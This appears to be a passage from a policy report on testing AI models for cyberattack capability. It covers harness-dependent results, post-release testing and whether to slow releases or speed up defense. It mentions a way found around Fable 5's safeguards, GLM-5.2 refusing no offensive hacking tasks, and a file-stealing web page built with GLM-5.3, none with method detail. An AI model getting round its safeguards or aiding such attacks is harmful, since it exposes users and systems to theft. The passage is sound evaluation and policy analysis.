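A laboratory tests a model in the harnesses that exist at the time. Months later, someone may build a better one in which the same model can do things it failed at in the test. In experiments by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 solved nearly twice as many command-line tasks in one harness as in another, so testers who used only the worse one would have seen about half of what the model could do.

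Harnesses also determine what an agent can damage. Staufer and colleagues argue that dangerous behavior depends on an agent's tools, memory and permissions, which the model's developer often doesn't control. A company that sells a kit for building agents can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. Each may assume the other has done the safety testing. An outside developer who switches to a new model on release day has had no time to test it, unless the laboratory gave them early access.

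Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk of cyberattacks, and that tests should measure the model together with its harness, tools and freedom to act. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber defense, but harness comparisons support it on this point.

Testers have partial remedies. They can put the model in a loop with tools before release, as the Alignment Research Center did with GPT-4. AISI has models attempt whole attacks on simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of AISI's simulations. Testers can also return to a model after release, when better harnesses exist. According to Lambert, Epoch AI did this with GLM-5.3 and built a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user who merely visited it. Outsiders can report flaws through an official program for 18 of the 30 agents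 in the Index.

None of these can show that a model will stay harmless in every future harness. A good result before release is best treated as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a later test shows that a closed model can do more harm, the developer can add a classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. For an open-weight model, the only remaining remedy is to strengthen the defenses of whatever it could attack.

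### Slow the models or speed up the defense?

People who want slower or staged releases can point to the Firefox patches, because without the restrictions on Mythos Preview, attackers would have gained access to it on the same day as Mozilla. The case also shows how hard it is to hold a model back for long enough. On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for such models. It released Fable 5 to the public 18 days later, and within days the US government knew of a way around the model's safeguards.

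A few go further and want to block the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* objects that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equally durable bottleneck, so Toner supports short, targeted delays but not a permanent ban.

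Others would focus on faster defense and give as many defenders as possible access to strong models. Their best evidence is the 2,100 patches that ordinary business customers made with a public model, and the PHP flaw, which researchers found and reported before any known attack. Lambert adds that open models help balance attack and defense. But wide access also helps attackers. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. More access also does little for maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle and need money, staff and help writing patches.

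A third group thinks society already has enough time because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, institutions adopt new technology slowly. Lambert offered some evidence for a similar view in early October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month with little visible harm. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A flaw is only one part of an attack; in the Firefox example, the attacker must still get people to visit the page. After the disclosures later in October, Lambert largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

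Slow adoption protects an organization from the agents it hasn't installed. For example, an attacker couldn't take over OpenClaw at a bank that never ran it. Slow adoption gives much less protection against agents that other people run, because criminals can try a new model without anyone's approval. It can even increase the risk, since a hospital that takes months to approve new software may take just as long to install a security update.
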